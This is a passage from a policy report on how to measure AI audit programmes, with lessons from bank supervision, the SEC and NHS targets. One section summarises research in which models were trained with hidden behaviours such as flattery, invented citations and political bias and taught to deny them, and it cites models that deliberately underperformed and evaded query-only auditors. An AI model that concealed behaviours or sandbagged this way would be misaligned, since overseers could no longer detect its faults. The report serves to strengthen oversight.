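The covariance, c, is positive when problems that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. In the example, p and q are both 0.35, so pq is 0.1225, and c is 0.0625. The estimate is therefore the true total of 40 divided by about 1.5. If the teams' strengths were unrelated, c would be zero and the estimate would be right on average.

In the extreme case, both teams carefully follow the same checklist and find the same 12 problems. The formula then gives a total of 12, with none missed, no matter how many problems the checklist leaves out. AI auditors could easily come close to this if they all used the same public tests and AI models as assistants.

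The estimate will instead be too high if team A specialises in computer security and team B in the model's behaviour, because they will have few findings in common. False findings have the same effect, since they lengthen each list without adding to the overlap. The estimate also depends heavily on who decides whether two findings describe the same problem. If the teams report 12 and 10 findings, an overlap of 5 gives an estimate of 24 problems and an overlap of 7 gives 17.

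A supervisor should therefore give both teams the same scope but choose teams that work differently. It should usually treat the resulting estimate as a minimum. Duplicating a whole AAL-2 audit would cost another million dollars or more. Duplicating the work in one area, such as controls on AI agents, would be cheaper, but the estimate would apply only to that area.

### Planted problems

A supervisor can plant known problems so that it doesn't have to estimate how many exist. If it plants 20 and the auditors report 8, their estimated detection rate is 40 per cent. With only 20 planted problems, luck affects the result a lot, and the 95 per cent interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 22 to 61 per cent.

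If the same auditors reported 10 real problems, a detection rate of 40 per cent implies 25 real problems in all, but across that range the total could be anywhere from about 16 to 46. If auditors reported 40 of 100 planted problems, the range would narrow to about 31 to 50 per cent. Few companies would tolerate 100 planted problems in one audit, so a supervisor would probably have to combine results from several.

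The New York Comptroller used a version of this method on the city's complaint system. Its staff called the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt. The test helps explain why the department received so few complaints. Without it, the department might have taken the low number as a sign that employers were obeying the law.

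#### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test AI auditors by training unwanted behaviour into a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four human teams a language model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 30 to 95 per cent, and the result covers one hidden objective in one model. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer.

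Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and gave each model one of 14 unwanted behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models in several ways, so that some would be harder to investigate than others, and trained all of them not to admit the behaviour when asked.

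The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three other ways of prompting the model, which the investigator had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
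| The same three, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The scoring is generous. A human auditor who submitted ten findings, nine of them wrong, would be thought to have done poor work, and a company would have to investigate all ten. But a more capable investigator might do much better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the difficulty in using tools to diminish as AI agents improve.

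#### How much access helped

Brundage and colleagues base their assurance levels on the idea that auditors who see more can detect more. In *AuditBench*, tools that examine or alter the model's internal workings helped only sometimes. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to investigate, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on the models trained more strongly not to confess. The best tools overall needed no access to the model's internals.

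Sheshadri and colleagues examined why useful tools often failed to help. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, the investigator never used it. The honesty tool made models confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and misread it. One model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

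So a supervisor can't infer a high detection rate from the amount of access an auditor had. But *AuditBench* tested only access to a model. Much of what the higher assurance levels add is access to a company's logs, documents and staff, and the results don't show that auditors can do without it. Even for models, ordinary queries are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors limited to such queries could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

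### Whether planted problems resemble real ones

A detection rate for planted problems is useful only if auditors find real problems about as easily. *AuditBench* shows how much the rate can depend on which problem is planted. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. A supervisor who planted only one of these behaviours would have estimated a detection rate of either 94 or 27 per cent, depending on the choice. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found them in 37 and 41 of 64 runs respectively, so auditors with different tools may also miss different problems.

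The researchers ran each set of tools about 900 times, which gives a fairly precise success rate for these 56 models. But they planted only 14 behaviours, and repeating the test can't show whether a fifteenth would be much easier or harder to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues think that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Their models may also have had faults that nobody planted, and an investigator who reported one received no credit. The models could also be unrealistically hard to audit, because the researchers trained them not to confess, while many real problems are not hidden at all. The invented developer's logs recorded every visit to the password store, and an auditor only had to read them.

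Auditors should also find problems other than unwanted behaviour in a model. To test an audit of a whole company, a supervisor would need to plant faults in records and procedures as well. It could add invented agent sessions to the logs that the auditor samples, showing an agent opening an empty decoy password store. It could also file a favourable test result without the unfavourable ones that belong with it. Somebody at the company would have to know, so that staff don't waste time on a false emergency and can remove the faults afterwards. But the supervisor should choose the faults and tell as few people as possible, because a company that wants a respected auditor's approval has a reason to give the auditor hints.

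Planted problems are best modelled on real ones that auditors have missed, including those behind AI incidents that came to light after an outside assessment. The supervisor should publish the results separately for each kind of problem and state how many it planted. It can also compare the results with an estimate based on the overlap between two teams' findings. If auditors find 40 per cent of the planted problems but the overlap suggests that they find 60 per cent of real ones, the planted problems may be harder than real ones, or the two teams may share a blind spot. Giving both teams the same planted problems would help to show which explanation is right, since teams with a shared blind spot would tend to miss the same ones.

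## Problems fixed: from a closed finding to a repair that lasts

A company that says it has fixed a problem may have written a plan, changed some software, or had an outsider try to get round the change. A single count of fixed problems doesn't show which of these it did. A programme can audit every company on time and find many problems, yet do little good if the repairs come late or don't work. American bank supervisors learned this in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

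### What "fixed" can mean

Suppose that a frontier AI developer has 100 safety problems and its auditors find 40 of them, a detection rate of 40 per cent. Two years later, the 40 findings might have got this far:

| Stage | Findings that reached it | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor accepted the company's plan | 38 | 95% |
| The company reported that the repair was complete | 34 | 85% |
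| The supervisor closed the finding | 30 | 75% |
| An independent tester found that the repair worked | 27 | 67.5% |
| The problem was still absent a year later | 24 | 60% |

A fix rate is the share of findings that a company has repaired. The developer could truthfully report any of the five percentages as its fix rate, so a reader needs to know which stage counts as repaired.

A good plan for fixing a problem is weak evidence that the problem has been fixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its report *Bank Regulation* (2023) examined why two large banks had just failed. At one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors generally agreed that the bank's plans were reasonably designed to solve the problems they had found, but the bank failed before it had carried out many of the plans.

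A company's report that it has fixed a problem is not much better. The FDIC supervised Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. FDIC staff told GAO that the bank's managers would report an issue as resolved, but examiners would then test some transactions and find that it wasn't. The FDIC then had to make the same recommendations again.

Even an independent test can mislead if it is too small. The invented developer's AI agents opened a password store in 20 of 500 sessions, or 4 per cent. If the company repaired nothing and a tester watched 50 ordinary sessions, the company would still have a 13 per cent chance (0.96 to the power of 50) of passing because no agent opened the store. With 100 sessions the chance falls below 2 per cent. A tester can also improve the test by having the agents try to reach the passwords, instead of waiting for one to do so.

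### How much of the danger the repairs remove

The share of a company's problems that an audit removes is roughly:

share removed = d × r × h

Here d is the detection rate, r is the share of findings that the supervisor closes as repaired, and h is the share of those repairs that hold. In the example, 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the audit has removed 24 per cent of the problems, although the supervisor can report a fix rate of 75 per cent.

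Of the 76 problems that remain, auditors never found 60. The supervisor hasn't closed another 10, and the other 6 are recorded as closed although the repair never worked or didn't last. If the company repaired every finding, the share of problems removed would rise only to 32 per cent. If every closed repair held, it would rise to 30 per cent. Both improvements together would raise it only to 40 per cent, because a company can't deliberately repair a problem it doesn't know about. Doubling the detection rate without improving repairs would raise it to 48 per cent. A supervisor with an unremarkable fix rate may therefore do more good by improving the audits than by pursuing the last few repairs.

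The formula leaves out some things that could change the result. One repair may remove several problems if they share a cause. For example, a developer that limits what all its agents can do might protect the password store and three other systems that no auditor looked at. Partly for this reason, the FDIC reminded its staff in 2023 to always tell a bank the root cause of a problem. But a repair can also create new problems. The formula also ignores how serious each problem is.

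#### When the lower fix rate is better

Suppose that one audit programme has recorded 20 findings, all minor, and another has recorded 10, of which 4 are serious:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings closed | None recorded | 4 of 4 |
| Minor findings closed | 18 of 20 | 2 of 6 |
| All findings closed | 18 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Fix rate | 90% | 60% |

Programme A has the higher fix rate and three times as many repairs. But Programme B has dealt with four serious hazards, and only minor problems remain. Programme A could raise its rate further, to 28 out of 30 (93 per cent), by recording ten more unsigned forms and getting them signed.

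Separate fix rates for each grade of severity would solve most of this, but they wouldn't show why Programme A has no serious findings. Its companies may have had no serious problems, or its auditors may have only reviewed forms.

### How long repairs take and whether they last

Time to fix runs from the day an auditor records a finding to the day an independent tester confirms the repair. Averaging it over only the repaired findings leaves out the slowest cases. Suppose a company repairs five findings in two months each and still hasn't repaired another five after a year. The average is two months. If the company repairs one of the old findings in the fourteenth month, the average doubles to four months, so the extra repair makes the company look slower.

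A better measure is the share of findings repaired within a fixed period, such as six months, counting only findings that are at least that old. The company in this example would score 50 per cent, and finishing an overdue repair couldn't lower its score.

Recurrence is the share of verified fixes where the same problem returns within a set period. In the example with 40 findings, 27 repairs passed a test and 3 of those problems came back within a year, so recurrence is 11 per cent. AI developers may well have higher recurrence than banks, because they replace their models and software often, and an engineer building a new version can easily leave out last year's fix.

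Auditors will underestimate recurrence unless they look for it. If next year's auditors do another general audit and find 40 per cent of all problems, they will on average notice only about one of the three that returned, and recurrence will seem to be about 4 per cent. A supervisor should have somebody repeat the original test for each closed finding, or for a random sample if there are too many.

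A supervisor can record two dates, the day the repair passed its test and the day it passed again. The finding then needn't stay open after the repair. The OCC blamed inflated counts on bank examiners' habit of leaving repaired findings open.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of its failure, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into securities, largely long-term ones. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the California regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

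The bank's supervisors would have looked satisfactory if judged by completed examinations. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had examined the bank as often as its manual required (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Between 2018 and the bank's failure, the Reserve Bank carried out more than 30 examinations in addition to the regular ones that produce ratings.

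The supervisors also found many problems, and they had known for years about several of the weaknesses that brought the bank down. The bank had 31 findings open when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. But the supervisors missed some of the danger. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk but mentioned them only informally, and they issued no finding about them until November 2022.

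#### What was still open

The Federal Reserve published a list of the 31 findings with the date of each. Twelve required the bank's immediate attention. One of these, about repairing vulnerabilities in its computer systems, dated from June 2020 and was still open 33 months later. Of the 31 findings, 15 had been open for more than a year.

The subjects of open findings matter as much as their number. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, names three critical weaknesses: governance and risk management, liquidity (whether the bank could find enough cash if customers withdrew their money), and interest rates and investments. Only about ten of the open findings directly concerned these. At least 13 were about information technology and data, such as who could log in to which systems. If the bank had repaired those 13, it would have had about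 40 per cent fewer open findings but could still have failed on the same day.

GAO's counts of the findings issued each year can be combined with the Federal Reserve's list to show how far the bank had got:

| Year of the finding | Issued | Open at failure | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | 1 | 93% |
| 2020 | 9 | 2 | 78% |
| 2021 | 19 | 12 | 37% |
| 2022 | 15 | 15 | 0% |
| January–March 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

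The percentages are approximate, because GAO's counts add up to 58 and the Federal Reserve's own total is 54. Overall, supervisors had closed a little under half of the findings. That average is not very informative by itself, since any bank would have closed more of its 2019 findings than its 2022 ones. The 2021 figure is more worrying, because nearly two-thirds of that year's findings, including all six about liquidity, were still open when the bank failed, even though every finding from that year was at least 14 months old.

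#### How the repairs slipped

In February 2021 supervisors told the bank that they were preparing an enforcement action over its information technology. The Federal Reserve OIG reports that officials dropped the action and decided to monitor the bank's progress instead, after learning that lawyers in Washington would have to review it. Staff told the Federal Reserve's own reviewers that they hadn't expected policymakers to pursue the action.

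The six liquidity findings followed in November 2021. Supervisors considered lowering the bank's ratings that autumn but waited, partly because a previous team had rated it satisfactory only a few months earlier. In May 2022 they gave the bank seven more months to deal with one of the liquidity findings that had required immediate attention. This was reasonable, because the bank had made material progress, according to GAO, and needed time to finish the changes and make sure they would last. But a supervisor who allows time for a lasting repair also has to consider how to protect the public until it is finished. The bank could have held more cash in the meantime, for example.

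Meanwhile, the bank's managers sometimes dealt with a warning by changing how they measured the risk. When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, they changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. From July the bank repeatedly failed its internal test of whether it could survive large withdrawals. Managers arranged some extra funding but also made the test's assumptions less conservative.

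Supervisors finally lowered the bank's ratings in August 2022 and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which a bank commits to specific repairs. Several offices had to agree on the text, and they delayed it further while they considered whether to include the results of upcoming examinations. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed more than seven months later. The Federal Reserve restricted the parent company's acquisitions of other financial firms in September 2022, but this did not address the bank's deposits or securities.

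In the letter accompanying its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's managers and directors, then supervisors who "failed to take forceful enough action". The review attributes the delay partly to a culture in which staff felt they had to gather more evidence than before and reduce the burden on banks.

Closing the 31 findings might not have saved the bank. The liquidity findings mostly concerned its tests, limits and plans, so a bank that had repaired them might have understood its danger better without holding any more cash. The Federal Reserve also blames weaker regulation and acknowledges that it is hard to separate the causes of a single event. The case does show that a danger can keep growing after supervisors have recorded the problem and there is an agreed plan to fix it by a set date.

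### Deadlines for tougher action

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) looked for a rule that should have made supervisors act sooner on Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's guidance listed ten factors for examiners to consider before turning a finding into an enforcement action, including how many findings were open and how serious they were, but it set no threshold for the number. The bank already had 17 open findings at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management.

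GAO recommended measurable criteria. Federal Reserve officials replied that examiners need discretion for each bank's circumstances, and that specific criteria could leave them little room when new risks emerge. This objection is fair, and it applies even more to AI, where nobody can list next year's risks. But discretion also allowed Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors to wait for one more examination.

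In August 2023, the FDIC adopted a reasonable compromise that requires examiners to consider enforcement if a bank hasn't corrected a serious finding by the end of an examination cycle, or if the problem has come back. An examiner who decides against enforcement must justify the decision in writing to a manager. Had the rule existed then, examiners would have had to consider tougher action against Signature Bank as early as 2019. A finding from that year about the bank's plans for a cash shortage was still open when the bank failed. GAO objected that the rule didn't require examiners to take tougher action, and the FDIC said it intended to strengthen the rule.

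Waiting for harm to appear in a company's financial results would be worse. *Act early or pay later* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, observes that the banks in the 2023 turmoil met their numerical requirements. Old, unrepaired findings gave an earlier warning. An AI supervisor could adopt something like the FDIC's rule with shorter deadlines, perhaps 30 days for a serious finding, since a developer may release several models between two annual audits.

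### Who should test the repair

In the small sample of findings that the Federal Reserve OIG reported on in July 2026, supervisors often took several months to close a finding after the bank submitted its evidence. The inspector general called these delays untimely, partly because if a repair is incomplete, the problem persists and may get worse while the evidence awaits review. Banks that have done the work also have to wait for an answer.

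By the time the report appeared, the Federal Reserve had changed its procedure. Since October 2025, supervisors have generally left testing repairs to the bank's internal auditors. Supervisors check that the auditors' work was complete and of good quality, and they test the repair themselves only if they have rated the internal audit department unsatisfactory. This should make closing a finding faster, and internal auditors know the bank's systems well, but they work for the bank. Many findings closed this way won't count as verified fixes, because nobody outside the bank has tested the repair.

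The new procedure depends on supervisors having an up-to-date opinion of the internal auditors. An official told the inspector general that supervisors review an internal audit department roughly once every three years, and the report suggests that the Federal Reserve consider doing so more often. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, examiners carried out dedicated reviews of internal audit in December 2018 and October 2022. In the second, they judged four of eight areas to be below expectations, and a broader review earlier in 2022 had already raised concerns. The bank had tripled in size between the two dedicated reviews, so for much of that time a supervisor relying on the 2018 rating would have been trusting a department built for a much smaller company.

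Few AI developers are likely to have internal auditors as experienced as a large bank's. A supervisor could let these auditors confirm minor repairs, and send an outsider to test the serious repairs and a random sample of the minor ones. If the outsider often disagrees with the internal auditors, the supervisor will know not to rely on their confirmations.

### How GAO follows up its own recommendations

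GAO can't order an agency to act, so it publicly tracks whether agencies follow its recommendations. The web page for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) gives the status of each recommendation with a dated comment. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt clearer and more measurable criteria for enforcement. The Federal Reserve agreed, but the recommendation was still open in August 2026, 29 months after publication. Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they had held training sessions in 2025 and were still evaluating the procedures. GAO said it would assess the changes once they were final.

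This is stricter than counting accepted plans or taking an agency's word. Calculating an implementation rate (the share of recommendations that agencies have carried out) from such entries still requires deciding how many years to allow, because nearly all of last month's recommendations will be open.

The main objection to an implementation rate is that an auditor can raise it by asking for less. Suppose eight of an auditor's ten recommendations are for things the agency had already decided to do. If the agency does those eight and ignores the other two, the rate is 80 per cent, even though the auditor may have changed nothing.

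The wording of a recommendation can have a similar effect. In 2011 GAO recommended that bank regulators consider new triggers for early action, based on signs of trouble other than a shortage of capital. The regulators set up a working group, considered the idea and didn't adopt it. They had arguably done what GAO asked, but they still had no such trigger when Silicon Valley Bank got into difficulty in 2023. GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring one, but as of February 2026 Congress had not acted.

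GAO sometimes keeps a recommendation that an agency rejects, even though this can lower its implementation rate. In November 2024 another report in the series, also called *Bank Supervision*, recommended that the FDIC regularly move the managers who oversee large banks to different banks, so that they don't become too close to the people they supervise. The FDIC disagreed, but GAO kept the recommendation.

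That report also notes how each agency responded to the recommendations, which suggests a simple remedy. Before publication, an auditor can record whether the audited organisation already agrees with each recommendation or is already doing the work, then report a separate rate for each group. The rate for disputed recommendations will be lower, but it is better evidence that the auditor had some influence. The same method would work for AI audits, where a company that pays its auditor may well welcome a list of repairs it had already scheduled.

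### Does anyone need the power to compel repairs?

Miranda Bogen doubts that outside testing alone will change what companies do, and she pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, but Congress has yet to settle whether companies must fix the problems the evaluators find.

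The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports her argument only in part, because its supervisors had ample powers and barely used them. Even so, Federal Reserve staff told GAO that pressure from supervisors had led the bank to replace its chair, chief risk officer and treasurer, and to consider risk when setting bonuses. These changes came too late, but they suggest that companies respond somewhat to findings even before anyone threatens them. A power to compel repairs probably helps most when the company knows the date on which the supervisor will use it.

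One objection to such powers is that publicity, customers or a company's own board will force it to act without them. Publicity could not do this at Silicon Valley Bank, because bank supervisors' findings are confidential. They are kept secret for a good reason, since publishing them could start a bank run, and the withdrawals in March 2023 showed how fast a run can be. AI developers don't face bank runs, but a published description of an open password store would help thieves. A supervisor could instead publish only the number of serious findings that each company has left unrepaired past the deadline, which would embarrass a slow developer without telling anyone how to break in. Facebook's case suggests that publicity is more effective when a regulator can also impose penalties, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal brought the company a heavy fine as well as embarrassment.

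Customers can be quick and ruthless when their own money is at stake, as the bank's depositors were. A hospital or bank that buys an AI service could refuse to renew its contract until an outsider has tested a repair. It has much less reason to do so if the danger is mainly to other people, for example if a thief could copy a model and use it for cyberattacks. Customers are therefore more likely to demand repairs to the products they use than to research models they never see.

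A board of directors can order a repair without waiting for a regulator or a scandal. Silicon Valley Bank's board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise, and until 2022 it tied executives' pay to short-term profits and the share price, with no measure of risk. Managers didn't properly warn the board about the shortage of cash until November 2022. If a board heard about serious findings directly from the auditor and held back executives' bonuses until an outsider had tested the repairs, it might get problems fixed faster than a $1 million fine would.

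## How performance targets change what auditors, regulators and companies do

When a board ties bonuses to tested repairs, executives can earn them by fixing problems, but also by talking the auditor out of recording a problem or by agreeing to a repair so narrow that it is bound to pass. Auditors and supervisors have similar choices when they are judged by a number. Studies of financial regulators, hospitals and government purchasing show how people tend to respond to such targets, and that some targets work.

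### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had relied on statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy that had since broken down. *Goodharts law* (2018) reproduces his own account of this. He would have expected the relationships to weaken somewhat after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

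Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, reached a harsher conclusion at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is that the number stops being a good guide, and Campbell's law adds that the work itself may get worse.

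One of Campbell's examples resembles a fix rate. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police had solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime. The rate also rose when a burglar confessed to other unsolved burglaries, which could get him a lighter sentence. Skolnick, who studied the practice in the 1960s, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they hadn't committed, which would mean the police were closing cases while the real burglars remained free.

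### An auditor with two tasks

A target can make work worse even if nobody cheats. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure well. A simplified version of their model can be applied to an auditor in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that an auditor spends *a* days a month finishing audits, which means filling in forms and filing reports, and *b* days looking deeply, which means reading logs and following up anything odd. The supervisor can count finished audits, so it pays a bonus of *w* for each day's worth of finishing. It can't see how deeply the auditor looks. The auditor also takes some pride in the job, worth *m* for each day spent on either task. Effort becomes more tiring as the days add up, so the auditor's overall satisfaction is:

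U = w·a + m·(a + b) − ½a² − ½b² − k·a·b

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, describes how much the two tasks compete. If *k* is 0, a day of paperwork leaves the auditor just as fresh for reading logs. If *k* is close to 1, both tasks draw on the same time and energy.

The auditor adds days to each task until one more would cost as much effort as it brings in:

a + k·b = m + w

b + k·a = m

Solving these two equations gives:

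a = m/(1 + k) + w/(1 − k²)

b = m/(1 + k) − k·w/(1 − k²)

The bonus has a minus sign in the last line. Whenever the tasks compete at all, a larger bonus for finishing audits reduces the time spent looking deeply. With *m* = 6 and *k* = 0.5, the auditor's month looks like this:

| Bonus for finishing (w) | Days finishing (a) | Days looking deeply (b) | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
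| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

At the largest bonus, the auditor works 50 per cent more but no longer examines anything in depth. The amount of completed work triples, so a supervisor who saw only that figure would think the bonus a great success.

#### When a flat salary is better

Suppose that a day of finishing is worth *p* to the public and a day of looking deeply is worth *q*. A slightly larger bonus adds some finishing, and each added day removes *k* days of looking deeply. The bonus itself only moves money from the supervisor to the auditor. Leaving it aside, the last day of finishing costs the auditor *w* more in effort than it brings in pride, so its net value is *p* − *w*. The last day of looking deeply costs exactly what it brings, so losing it loses the whole of *q*. The supervisor should stop raising the bonus when the gain equals the loss, or *p*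 − *w* = *k*·*q*. The best bonus is therefore:

w = p − k·q

If *p* is 3, *q* is 2 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 2. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 3, the formula gives −0.5. A negative bonus would pay auditors to leave their audits unfinished, so the supervisor should offer no bonus and pay a flat salary.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. The strong response is part of the reason, because it takes effort away from work the incentives don't reward. The model also allows for workers who dislike uncertain pay, which is another reason to keep bonuses small.

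A supervisor that can measure depth, even roughly, has a better option. It could pay a second bonus, *v*, for each day's worth of looking deeply, perhaps judged by how many planted problems the auditor reports. The auditor's choice then becomes:

b = m/(1 + k) + (v − k·w)/(1 − k²)

Setting *v* equal to *k*·*w* keeps depth where it was under the flat salary. In the example, a bonus of 3 for finishing has to come with a bonus of at least 1.5 for depth. The accuracy payments to auditors in Gujarat similarly rewarded something that a count of reports doesn't measure. The supervisor could also give the two tasks to different people, so that whoever reads the logs never has to choose between reading them and meeting a deadline.

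The model assumes that a bonus doesn't change the auditor's pride, but people who are paid per report may come to care less about the rest of the work. It also assumes that the tasks compete, but sometimes they help each other, as when an auditor notices a gap in the evidence only while writing the report. In that case *k* is negative and a bonus for finishing increases depth. Some pressure to finish is also healthy, because an audit can't protect anyone if it never ends.

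Campbell described an employment office where the prediction came true. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the people easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

### How the SEC's case totals grew

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, reported a record 755 enforcement actions for 2014. Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, reviewed the 9,679 actions the SEC had listed since 2000 and found that much of the growth in the agency's annual totals came from what it chose to count.

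| | 2000 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 503 | 755 | +50% |
| Without follow-on and secondary actions | 388 | 507 | +31% |

A follow-on action usually bars someone from the industry after an earlier case has established what they did. In 2013, for example, the SEC sued an Atlanta lawyer for defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then barred him from the securities industry in one proceeding and suspended him from practising before the Commission in another. The SEC included all three actions in that year's total and counted him as three defendants.

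Enforcement was roughly flat from 2002 to 2014 if one also excludes contempt proceedings, which are brought against people who disobey earlier orders, and actions against companies that fail to file their periodic reports. The late-filing cases rose from 2 per cent of all actions in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2013. They are easy to win because the SEC doesn't have to prove intent or even carelessness, and the companies, usually empty shells, seldom reply.

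The late-filing cases were still worth bringing, because fraudsters often use the shares of dormant companies. Between 2005 and 2014 the SEC revoked the registration of 4,075 companies' shares. But as the number of easy cases rose, the number that required proof of fault fell, and members of Congress couldn't see that decline from the total number of cases.

The SEC could also raise its count of enforcement actions by splitting cases. A regulator that expects to litigate saves money by suing all the defendants together, but separate filings cost little once the defendants have agreed to settle. When the PCAOB and the SEC both acted against the same accounting firm and two of its partners, the PCAOB brought one action and the SEC brought three. Velikonja found no evidence that the SEC split cases to improve its figures. More often than not, it filed separately because some defendants had settled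 and others hadn't.

The SEC had a reason to want high figures, since it cites them when it asks Congress for money. Under federal law, if an agency misses a performance target three years in a row, the White House budget office may propose cutting the programme's budget or ending it. Several defence lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC using 'flawed metrics' to report enforcement actions* thought the agency was keener to settle near the end of its financial year in September. Defence lawyers are not neutral, but they do see when settlement offers are made.

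Ratios can mislead as much as totals. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reported that it cooperated with prosecutors and other agencies in 100 per cent of investigations. According to Velikonja, it had counted only the cases it referred to them. The CFTC also reported the share of investigations it closed within 12 months but, after several years of worsening results, planned to switch to the share closed within 18 months. There may have been a good reason for the change, but an AI supervisor could similarly make repairs look faster by reporting the share completed within 60 days instead of 30.

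Neither agency's totals showed how much wrongdoing it had missed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Effective Is the SEC in Identifying Financial Reporting Errors?* (2017) makes a similar criticism of the SEC, which published how much work its reviewers of companies' financial reports did and how quickly they responded, but not how well they detected errors or fraud.

An AI supervisor could easily produce a similar run of records. It might count an audit, a test of a repair and a visit to check documents as three examinations of one developer. If legislators wanted more enforcement, it could bring cases against companies that updated their safety frameworks a week late. Those cases would be easy to prove, and some would be worth bringing, but legislators would learn little from them about whether anyone had secured a password store.

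### Waiting times in English hospitals

The star ratings of the English health service had more serious consequences. From 2001 to 2005, the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service trust, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulances (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Managers of poorly performing trusts faced strong sanctions, and the system became known as "targets and terror". According to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait for planned hospital care fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

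In their longer article, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood say such a system assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that faulty measurement and gaming don't matter. They acknowledged the reported successes but found plenty of gaming. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Ambulance services had eight minutes to reach life-threatening emergencies, and some recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside that time, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit.

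The example that best fits the two-task model is an eye hospital in Bristol. It met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and some patients lost their sight as a result.

*Gaming in targetworld* (Hood 2006) found three kinds of gaming in British public services, all familiar from Soviet planning. Managers may hold back in a good year because they expect a harder target the next year (a ratchet effect). They may let good performance slip towards the minimum because nobody rewards them for exceeding it (a threshold effect). Or they may meet the target at the expense of its purpose, as the hospital in Bristol did. An AI developer that could repair serious problems in ten days might take 29 if the deadline were 30, especially if it feared that faster repairs would lead the supervisor to shorten the deadline.

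#### Did the targets work anyway?

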